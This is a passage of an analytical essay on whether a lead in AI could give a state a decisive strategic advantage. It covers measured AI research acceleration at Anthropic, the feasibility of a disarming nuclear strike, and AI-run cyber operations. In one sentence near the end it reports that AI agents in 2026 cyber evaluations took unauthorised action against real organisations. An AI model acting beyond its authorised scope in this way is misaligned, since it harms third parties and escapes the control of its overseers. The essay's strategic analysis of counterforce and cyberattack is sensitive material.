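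A stolen model would also help the thief more than a stolen weapon would, because it can do research. With enough chips, the rival in the six-month example could use the stolen model for AI research between thefts and keep advancing at roughly the leader's pace. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo now belongs to, thinks China could probably steal the leader's training recipe and follow within a few months, according to Globaia. A recipe is less convenient than a finished model because the thief has to do the training run itself, but it is more useful for building the next model.

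AI that writes and tests code quickly can also speed up imitation, by helping engineers understand stolen code, reproduce a published result or work out how a competitor trained its model. Anthropic evidently takes this danger seriously. When METR published a study of the company's research in November 2026, Anthropic removed much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, called the details commercially sensitive and said they might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If a written description could help rivals that much, the leader's advantage would be fragile once that description got out. The episode also fits Kokotajlo's prediction that a leader would keep such descriptions to itself.

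The better a follower's own AI is, the more it helps the follower copy the leader. A laboratory two months behind has AI nearly as capable as the leader's and can use it to catch up, but one facing a 38-fold gap may not understand what it has stolen. Copying is therefore most likely to stop a runaway lead early, while the gap is still small.

A limited supply of chips could hold back both the leader and its rivals, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power for experiments among the things that could slow the loop of AI improving AI, along with data, human judgement and the computing power that runs the AI researchers themselves. If experiments are the bottleneck, better AI researchers would mostly be waiting for results. A rival with as many chips as the leader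 could then nearly keep pace even if its AI were somewhat worse, while a rival with a fifth of the chips would fall behind even if it had stolen the leader's best model. Export controls on chips may therefore matter as much to this route to a decisive advantage as keeping the models secret.

### When the loop sustains itself

AI can make research faster without setting off an intelligence explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that separates the two cases. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms may make the next improvement easier to find or, more often, harder, because people find the easy ideas first. They also produce more capable AI, which helps find further improvements.

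Economists measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

*direct effect + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1*

In an illustrative case, the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of AI on discovery is 0.5 and the effect of algorithms on AI is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so algorithms that are 1% better produce new improvements only 0.8% faster, and the growth rate gradually falls. If AI becomes much more useful in research and its effect on discovery rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and the growth rate rises with each advance.

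Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from real data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, but the loop would need it to be four times as productive. In September 2026 they concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

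Their estimate is preliminary. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered several reasons why such an acceleration might fizzle out and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Measurements from inside one company

The most detailed evidence comes from an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which measures how much of the company's AI research is done by its own model, Claude. Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Globaia gives the monthly figures from March to August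 as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Claude also made the ratings, a possible conflict of interest, but they matched the staff's ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two employees who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. A bigger problem is that the share of work Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Claude presumably speeds up much of the remaining work too, since Anthropic says AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the total.

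In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below twofold but called it plausible that the speed-up had already passed that level. A twofold speed-up matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI produces one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July.

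METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising by about 15 points a year and were now rising by about 29. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

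The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its own documents, and that it later estimated about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

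However, the estimate depends heavily on method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it falls to 1.4 if the data include models from other laboratories. Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One reason to take the attribution seriously, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it lasted.

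Another of METR's findings suggests that much of the help AI gives employees doesn't translate into faster model improvement. Employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models improved only twice as fast. Employees may be overestimating how much AI helps them, doing more work that matters less, or waiting for the same experiments as before. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which predates METR's report, predicted this kind of friction. It argues that loss and repetition grow as a company adds more agents and chips, so progress looks more linear than explosive. METR, however, saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

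If AI doubles the speed of research, progress may simply continue at the new pace, or each gain may bring the next one sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, using a ratio that works like the reproduction number of a disease. When the ratio is above one, improvements amplify each other from one generation of models to the next, and when it is below one, they die away. Higher research productivity alone can speed up progress without changing the ratio.

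METR's data cannot yet show whether AI progress is holding at its current pace or compounding. Globaia reports that if the pace holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If progress is compounding, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years of progress, and all six of its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A seven-month lead means a factor of about 11 in time horizon if the pace holds. If progress compounds, it means a factor of roughly 130 to 430, provided the leader is still seven months ahead. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

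### How far ahead the leaders are

The leads that this process would magnify are short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November 2026 essay that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At twice the ordinary pace of progress, a three-month lead between American companies would give the leader a time horizon about 2.8 times as long as its rival's. A lead of six to twelve months over China would make the American time horizon 8 to 64 times as long.

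Public rankings suggest even smaller gaps. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March the top four companies were within 25 points on Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The Chinese company DeepSeek was 79 points behind the leader, which under the usual formula for such ratings means people would prefer the leading model's answer about 61% of the time. But votes on chat answers are a poor test of research ability, and the site cannot rank models that companies keep to themselves. METR's study included three recent internal models at Anthropic that were better than anything the public had seen. Competitors may have such models too, so nobody outside the companies knows how large the real gaps are.

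METR's result also does not show that Anthropic is pulling away, because no outside evaluator has published a comparable study of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese company. Google has said it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement in its own work. If every laboratory speeds up by using its own AI, the capability gaps between them can widen while their order stays the same, but if they speed up mainly through methods that spread between them, the followers will catch up sooner.

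A leader may also decide to give up part of its lead. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, a delay that Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. The company also keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If only American companies had to wait, they could lose a large part of a lead of six to twelve months.

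### From better AI to power over a rival

Suppose the lead survives all this and the leader's AI can carry out research projects hundreds of times as long as its rival's can. Kokotajlo's historical argument implies that this lead would be decisive, because it would be worth 30 years of ordinary progress. In his examples of steamships, aircraft and colonial conquest, the side with better weapons could destroy whatever its opponent sent into battle. Nuclear weapons changed this. If today's American military fought the Russia of 1996, it would have a 30-year lead but would still face thousands of nuclear warheads.

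Gains in AI research may also fail to carry over to the problems that matter in a war. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising the training of AI models, from broad ones that are useful elsewhere. The loop could improve narrow capabilities far more than broad ones. Training a model gives quick, measurable results that AI can learn from, but finding a submarine requires data from the ocean, which the leader's AI cannot produce by thinking faster.

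Physical construction also takes time. A leader seven months ahead might finish decades' worth of design work before its rival caught up, but its factories would have only seven months to build what the AI designed. At Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year, the leader could not double its factories in that time. A rival that saw the lead growing might also sabotage the project or attack it before the weapons were ready. A capability made only of software would avoid the manufacturing delay, but its effects would still depend on the rival's computers and the people who run them.

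Faster AI research may therefore produce a lead, the first of the five conditions, but not the other four. To turn that lead into a decisive strategic advantage, the leader's AI would have to solve a specific problem, such as locating every missile submarine, stopping nearly every warhead or cutting a government off from its own forces.

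## Could AI make a disarming nuclear strike possible?

A disarming strike, also called a counterforce strike, would remove the deterrent that lets a nuclear power resist whoever leads in AI. Strategists call the ability to carry one out without suffering serious retaliation "nuclear primacy". Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has made the most detailed case that AI could make primacy achievable. His argument does not depend on superintelligence or new physics. He thinks governments already know roughly how to do each part of the job but cannot afford to do all of it at once, and that AI could lower the cost.

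Interest in a disarming nuclear strike predates AI. According to Pimpale, the United States briefly had nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and a secret government study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, accurate new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The United States did not launch a strike in either decade.

### What the leader would have to achieve

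Pimpale divides the leader's task into six requirements, all of which it would have to meet at once.

| Requirement | Why it is hard today | How AI-assisted research might help |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Many nuclear states plan to fire back once their sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed | Missiles that arrive sooner, and interference with warning systems |
| Find and destroy submarines | Submarines are very hard to detect, and one can carry hundreds of warheads | Radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow what they find |
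| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Missile trucks disperse in a crisis | The same satellites |
| Destroy silos | Only something close to a direct hit works | More precise missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost more than the missiles they have to stop | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions of people | Precise weapons small enough to cause little fallout |

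He expects AI to help most with the submarines, the surviving missiles and the taboo. For the taboo, he estimates that precise, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. That estimate assumes the strike works; if it fails, the rival retaliates with ordinary nuclear warheads.

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. By then, AI does nearly all routine office work and most programming, and either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. He treats Russia only as a possible target because it has almost no AI industry. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a working capability.

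The lower end of that range looks optimistic, because he also expects missile defence to take three to five years to build and considers it indispensable. Each of the other methods will miss something, such as an undetected submarine or a truck under shelter when the satellite passed. Only missile defence can stop missiles launched from whatever they miss, so the better it works, the more the other methods can miss. The United States currently has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with a success rate of about 55%. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. They would have to stop only a few dozen leftover missiles rather than an intact arsenal.

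His argument depends on the price of those interceptors. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the shield would become the better investment. That would be a hundredfold fall, but elsewhere he expects the cost of military hardware to fall about tenfold. Even if AI achieved a tenfold fall, an interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as a missile, and a leader that needed several interceptors for every warhead would still spend more than its opponent.

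A second difficulty is that nobody can build a missile shield of that size in secret. Pimpale acknowledges that the shield fits an open build-up better than a covert one. Yet he thinks the strike would be easiest in peacetime and without warning, when most of the rival's submarines are in port and its missile trucks are in their garages. The leader would then have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the rival could respond. A rival that had watched thousands of interceptors go into orbit would have strong reason to keep its trucks on the road and more submarines at sea, and the leader would lose the stationary targets that made the problem manageable.

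### Accuracy and sensors

Concrete silos protect missiles from explosions at a distance, while trucks and submarines hide them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was eroding both kinds of protection. Concrete gives little protection against a missile accurate enough to land very close to the silo, and better sensors shrink the area in which a truck could be hiding. An abstract of the paper attributes the gains in accuracy and sensing to the computer revolution. Lieber and Press concluded that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent" and advised the United States to improve its counterforce capabilities.

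Eleven years earlier, they had modelled an American first strike against Russia that destroyed the entire Russian arsenal, even though they assumed that American weapons would perform much worse than expected, Mother Jones reported in 2006. Pimpale, who draws on the same paper, says it also makes several optimistic assumptions. The result depended partly on the decay of Russia's forces after the Cold War, and Russia has since modernised them. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that the two scholars who warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending were still making that case 17 years later.

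Carr and MacDonald, two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted that many of the relevant technologies were improving but denied that this proved a dramatically new era was beginning. They wanted much stronger evidence before concluding, as Lieber and Press had, that arms racing was nearly inevitable. Improvements in each technology do not show that the technologies would work together against an opponent trying to defeat them.

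Missile accuracy is also unlikely to give one country a lasting lead. Lieber and Press themselves wrote in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* that it rests on widely available technology that Russia, China, Pakistan and others could acquire. A country that perfected its missiles would soon have to worry that rivals could destroy its own silos. If AI gives one country a special advantage, it is more likely to be in finding an opponent's hidden weapons, and submarines are the hardest to find.

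### A century of undersea research in ten years

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the technology would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last of them made its first patrol, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what the submarine's designers could have expected at the end of its service. A navy can update a submarine's equipment but cannot replace the hull every few years.

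Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't predict whether or when it will happen. They point to real research behind it, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Engineers have long tried to use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes and to combine it with other signals. AI is also starting to help search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which could make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors practical outside a laboratory.

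Faster research would not extend detection range proportionally. The magnetic disturbance from a compact object weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times as sensitive can pick it up from only ten times as far away, and only if the sea's magnetic noise does not drown it out. A century of progress might yield a way around this limit, or might only reach it sooner. Researchers would also have to test their ideas at sea, and a navy would have to build many sensors and spread them across the oceans. Pruet and colleagues concede that scientists have rarely measured how much AI speeds up research and have no sound way to project its effect.

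The scenario is most useful as a warning to planners. A government that orders a submarine today is betting that it will still be hard to detect in half a century, and planners have always assumed that science would advance at its usual pace over that time.

### Why 95% is not enough

*Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) cites an American government estimate that China's stockpile was in the "low 600s" in 2024. If sensors and missiles worked almost perfectly and a strike destroyed 95% of 600 warheads, 30 would survive. Many of the 600 are not on long-range missiles from day to day, so China could fire fewer at once, although it could raise that number if it saw a crisis coming.

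The leader now has to stop those 30 warheads. Suppose it fires four interceptors at each one, every interceptor has a 55% chance of success, and the outcome of one shot has no effect on the others. All four miss with a probability of 0.45⁴, or about 4%, so the defence has about a 96% chance of stopping each warhead. The chance of stopping all 30 is 0.959³⁰, or about 28%. That leaves a 72% chance that at least one warhead gets through, and about a one in eight chance that three or more do.

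More interceptors quickly improve these odds.

| Interceptors per warhead | Interceptors fired | Chance that no warhead arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 28% |
| 6 | 180 | 78% |
| 8 | 240 | 95% |
| 10 | 300 | 99% |

On this calculation, the leader needs only a few hundred interceptors in the right place. (Pimpale's plan requires far more, partly because an interceptor in orbit spends most of its time over the wrong part of the world.) But the calculation assumes that each shot succeeds or fails independently, and real interceptors share a design, software and a network of sensors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes them all miss, so that all 30 warheads arrive. With eight interceptors per warhead, the chance that nothing arrives then falls from 95% to 86%, and no number of additional interceptors can raise it above 90%.

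Decoys also make a complete defense harder. If each warhead travels with nine decoys that the leader cannot distinguish from it, there are 300 targets instead of 30. The 240 interceptors that gave a 95% chance of stopping every warhead would not be enough to fire once at each target, and about 17 of the 30 warheads would get through on average.

The 95% figure for the strike itself can also mislead, because all the warheads on a submarine survive or are destroyed together. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. A strike that destroys everything else and has a 15% chance of missing one such submarine also leaves 30 warheads on average, but the actual number is either zero or 200. Against 200, those 240 interceptors would let through about 80.

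How many warheads a leader could accept is a political question, and American strategists have argued over it for decades. Acton and Panda describe two schools. One supports limiting the damage from a nuclear war, which is part of official American policy, and considers an attack that leaves an enemy with a tenth of its weapons far better than one that leaves it with all of them. Winter-Levy says that supporters of this view see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. The other school thinks that the United States could not meaningfully limit the damage from a war with China or Russia, since either could still cause a catastrophe. Acton and Panda don't choose between the schools, because nobody has fought a nuclear war that could settle the matter.

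A decisive strategic advantage requires more than damage limitation. A president already facing a nuclear attack might order a strike that would save most of the country. But to impose its will in peacetime, the leading actor would have to be willing to start a nuclear war, and its rival would have to believe that it was.

### The sea, the roads and cheap countermeasures

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, fairly present the case that AI could make a disarming strike possible before rejecting it. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy describes a system that combines sonar, magnetic detectors, radar satellites, intercepted signals and patrolling underwater drones, and uses machine learning to find patterns that people would miss.

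He then explains why the sea would still be a good place to hide. Seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, so radar cannot penetrate far. Low-frequency sound travels well but bends and scatters, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. The leader would have to search tens of millions of square miles and find every submarine at the same moment. Underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. Some sensors would also have to be placed in waters the rival patrols, where it could sabotage them.

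Pimpale expects more from satellites. Under some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar can detect, and certain lasers can reach submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. But he accepts that both methods reveal a submarine only briefly and the leader would need underwater drones to keep track of it. So the two sides disagree less about satellites than about whether AI can make enough drones to cover the oceans and follow submarines for weeks without losing them. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation over the next 20 years and beyond.

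Mobile launchers are easier targets. Winter-Levy calls finding them a natural use for AI, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China displays the trucks in parades in Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. But the countermeasures are cheap and do not require advanced AI. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and dummy trucks, and the real trucks can drive faster or move under cloud. Pimpale agrees that a rival could build decoys and tunnels fairly quickly.

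The leader would face a similar contest in missile defence. It would have less than half an hour to detect a launch, work out where the missiles are going and hit warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help tell warheads from decoys if it had good data to learn from, but the rival designs the decoys and can stage misleading tests for the leader's sensors to record. Winter-Levy says American officials are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered in other ways, such as by Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon would matter much, because it can reach only coastal targets and a country that could find every submarine could probably find a torpedo too.

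The rival can also build more weapons. Acton and Panda, who work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, point out that the United States has needed several interceptors to stop one warhead reliably, so an adversary can add warheads far more cheaply than the United States can add interceptors. They expect Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national missile shield, to provoke larger arsenals in China and Russia long before it could reduce the threat from either. China's stockpile tripled in five years, from the low 200s in 2019 to the low 600s in 2024. That is about as long as Pimpale thinks a leader would need to break out. American officials expect China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and a strike that destroyed 95% of 1,000 would leave 50.

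Even if the leader can hit new silos, it needs more warheads to do so. Acton and Panda report that planners generally assign two warheads to each silo, so 100 new Chinese silos would require 200 American warheads. The United States has nearly 2,000 in storage and could put some of them on missiles first. After that it would need to build new ones, and the main American laboratory for making plutonium cores for warheads has produced fewer than ten a year, against a national goal of 80. Acton and Panda think that expanding production would take decades even with unlimited money. China might do better as the leader, since it has a newer industrial base and builds silos quickly.

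A rival's fastest countermeasure is to raise its alert level. It could send its launchers and submarines out of their bases and prepare to fire as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. It could do much of this with weapons it already has. Much of Pimpale's scenario depends on striking before the rival's forces are on alert, so a permanently higher alert level would make the strike much harder, but it would also increase the risk of accidental war.

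### Whether the leader can adapt faster

Pimpale expects all of these countermeasures but argues that the leader's AI would find an answer to each one faster than the rival could invent the next, and would produce it more cheaply. In earlier arms races, both sides bore similar costs and eventually wanted to stop, but a leader whose costs kept falling would gain from continuing. The rival could keep building silos, but each one would add less to its safety than the last.

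This argument is convincing if both sides have to solve hard engineering problems, but weaker if one side only has to put up nets. It also depends on how much of the leader's time goes into design. Suppose a new satellite takes one year to design and two years to build and launch. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the whole project takes about 25 months instead of 36. Pimpale concedes that AI would stop speeding up research once it had to wait for people to run experiments, and that mass production depends on unwritten practical knowledge that AI may not easily acquire. He says it is an open question whether AI can greatly accelerate production on this scale.

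The leader would have its clearest advantage where it needed only new software. It might already own satellites that photograph every missile truck several times a day, and better AI might suddenly let it tell the real trucks from the dummies. Winter-Levy considers this possibility important because the rival, which can see interceptors going into orbit, might not notice an improvement in how the leader analyses its data. He and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion. They expect dangerous periods whenever AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt.

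The Cold War provides an example of such a window. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the submarines had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The American navy became good at tracking them. Pimpale says it could track almost all of them, while Winter-Levy says its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Both could be true, because tracking almost all of the submarines would not be enough for such a strike.

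Smaller nuclear powers with only a few submarines and little AI of their own are more vulnerable than China or Russia. But defeating one of them would not give an attacker a decisive strategic advantage, and alliances complicate even that. Pimpale notes that if China attacked the United States, it might also have to deal with the British and French arsenals, because the United States, Britain and France all belong to NATO.

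### A strike that nobody can rehearse

A leader could test its sensors on its own submarines and its interceptors on its own missiles, but it could never practise the whole operation against the rival's forces. Suppose its experts estimate a 95% chance of complete success for each of four tasks: delaying the rival's response, destroying its submarines, destroying its mobile launchers and destroying its silos. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 81%. The estimates would come from exercises and simulations, whose accuracy would depend on how much the leader knows about countermeasures that the rival is trying to hide.

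Lalwani asks what would happen if an adviser told the American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy. She cites Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who argues that states could also use AI to improve their deception. If the deception worked, the system would still report complete certainty.

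Even a president who trusted the system might decide not to strike. Winter-Levy argues that the United States held back during its nuclear monopoly after 1945 partly because its leaders doubted the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want to start another war. He adds that a leader choosing between a first strike and losing an AI race would know much more about what nuclear war looks like than about what losing the race would mean.

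The leader might avoid these doubts by never launching the strike. Pimpale suggests that the rival might give in without a fight if the leader built its forces openly and the rival concluded that resistance was hopeless. But to convince the rival, the leader would have to reveal enough about its sensors and weapons for the rival to start looking for weaknesses. A rival with 600 warheads could also reasonably doubt that the leader would risk losing several of its own cities by relying on a system that had never faced a real attack.

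The rival might also turn to weapons that need no missile. Pimpale considers a threat to spread radioactive fallout by setting off bombs on the rival's own territory. He thinks this could deter even a far more advanced opponent, although carrying it out would harm the rival most and outrage everyone else. The threat would be hard to believe, but the leader could not be certain it was a bluff.

### Danger from a capability that may not exist

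A government that sees a threat to its nuclear weapons will protect them without waiting for proof that the threat is real. Acton and Panda write that China's use of AI in surveillance could threaten American submarines, or at least appear to. Many of the precautions a government could take against such a threat make accidents more likely. It may let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire if it fears losing contact with its forces, or plan to launch its silo-based missiles at the first sign of an attack if it fears they will not survive.

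Soviet officers came close to such a mistake in 1983, when an early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported a fault instead of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses the episode to show what people can contribute when machines are wrong. The article also argues that states which trust their ability to retaliate are less likely to hand dangerous tasks to AI. A rival that wrongly believed in the leader's superiority could therefore rely more on automated warnings and give its officers less time to question them.

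The leader could be the one that is wrong. According to the same article, users often overrate new technology and so check its output less carefully. A leader that overrated its sensors might take risks in a crisis because it thought it could disarm its rival if necessary. The rival, knowing that its submarines were safe, would not understand why its threats had stopped working.

Fear of losing a deterrent can also lead to an early attack. Pruet and colleagues consider two states, one of which is permanently behind in AI and must choose between waiting and trying to cripple the leader's programme. If AI's military benefits arrive gradually, the weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If it expects them to arrive abruptly and be decisive, attacking becomes more attractive. The choice depends on what the weaker state expects, and it might expect a sudden breakthrough because the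 leader's politicians and companies had promised one.

Waiting for better evidence would also make some countermeasures less effective. Pimpale thinks that sabotaging the leader's AI programme would work best before its most capable models exist, because destroying data centres later would hinder the training of new models, but existing ones would still need little compute to run. So the rival would have the strongest incentive to act early, when it knew least about whether the threat was real.

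An arms-control treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 and that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on a replacement. Pimpale expects the leading country to demand large concessions for giving up an advantage it believes is growing. He suggests that it could make its promises credible by depositing recent missile designs or AI models, which its rival would receive if the leading country cheated. Such a bargain would be easiest to reach while neither side was sure it would lead.

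## Could AI-run cyber operations disable a rival state?

Cyber operations avoid the construction delays of most other routes. Putting interceptors into orbit takes factories and years of work, but a leader in AI could copy an AI hacker onto chips it already owns. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee in 2025 that AGI might become good enough at breaching an enemy's defences to allow a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. As an example of subnuclear dominance, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberweapon that would suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid and water systems.

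Either would be a disaster for the victim, but a nuclear power could still fire its missiles. To give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage, the operation would also have to stop the victim's nuclear forces from responding, or do so much harm that its government gave in.

This route combines three claims: that AI can find and exploit weaknesses faster than people, that it could do so across a whole country at once, and that the victim could not then retaliate or recover. Nearly all the published evidence is about how fast and skilled AI hackers are.

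### How good AI hackers are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that ends in full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts later that month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability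 advancing?* reported successes in 3 of 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts per model, luck may explain part of these differences. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI measures the trend with a separate set of shorter tasks, using time horizons like METR's but for an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed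 all six every time. A study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many critical real-world systems hardened against attack and develop working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI based the designation partly on expert-led tests in which Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

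Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, also found a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular tested different systems and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". Even if OpenAI's account is right, defeating many well-protected products is far less than disabling a country.

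In 2026, AI agents in cyber evaluations at both OpenAI and AISI also took unauthorised action against real organisations, so the danger extends beyond simulations.

### From one network to a whole country

AISI's ranges are easier than most real targets because no staff watch for intruders, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers included a path to full control. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

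*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from June, gives some idea of how AI attackers perform when defenders are present. Leading AI systems set off decoys, left warning signs and performed inconsistently from one run to the next. The paper described them as "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Astra, which came out later, is much stronger overall but not clearly better at staying hidden. It succeeded 52% of the time on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor, despite improving sharply in almost every other area.

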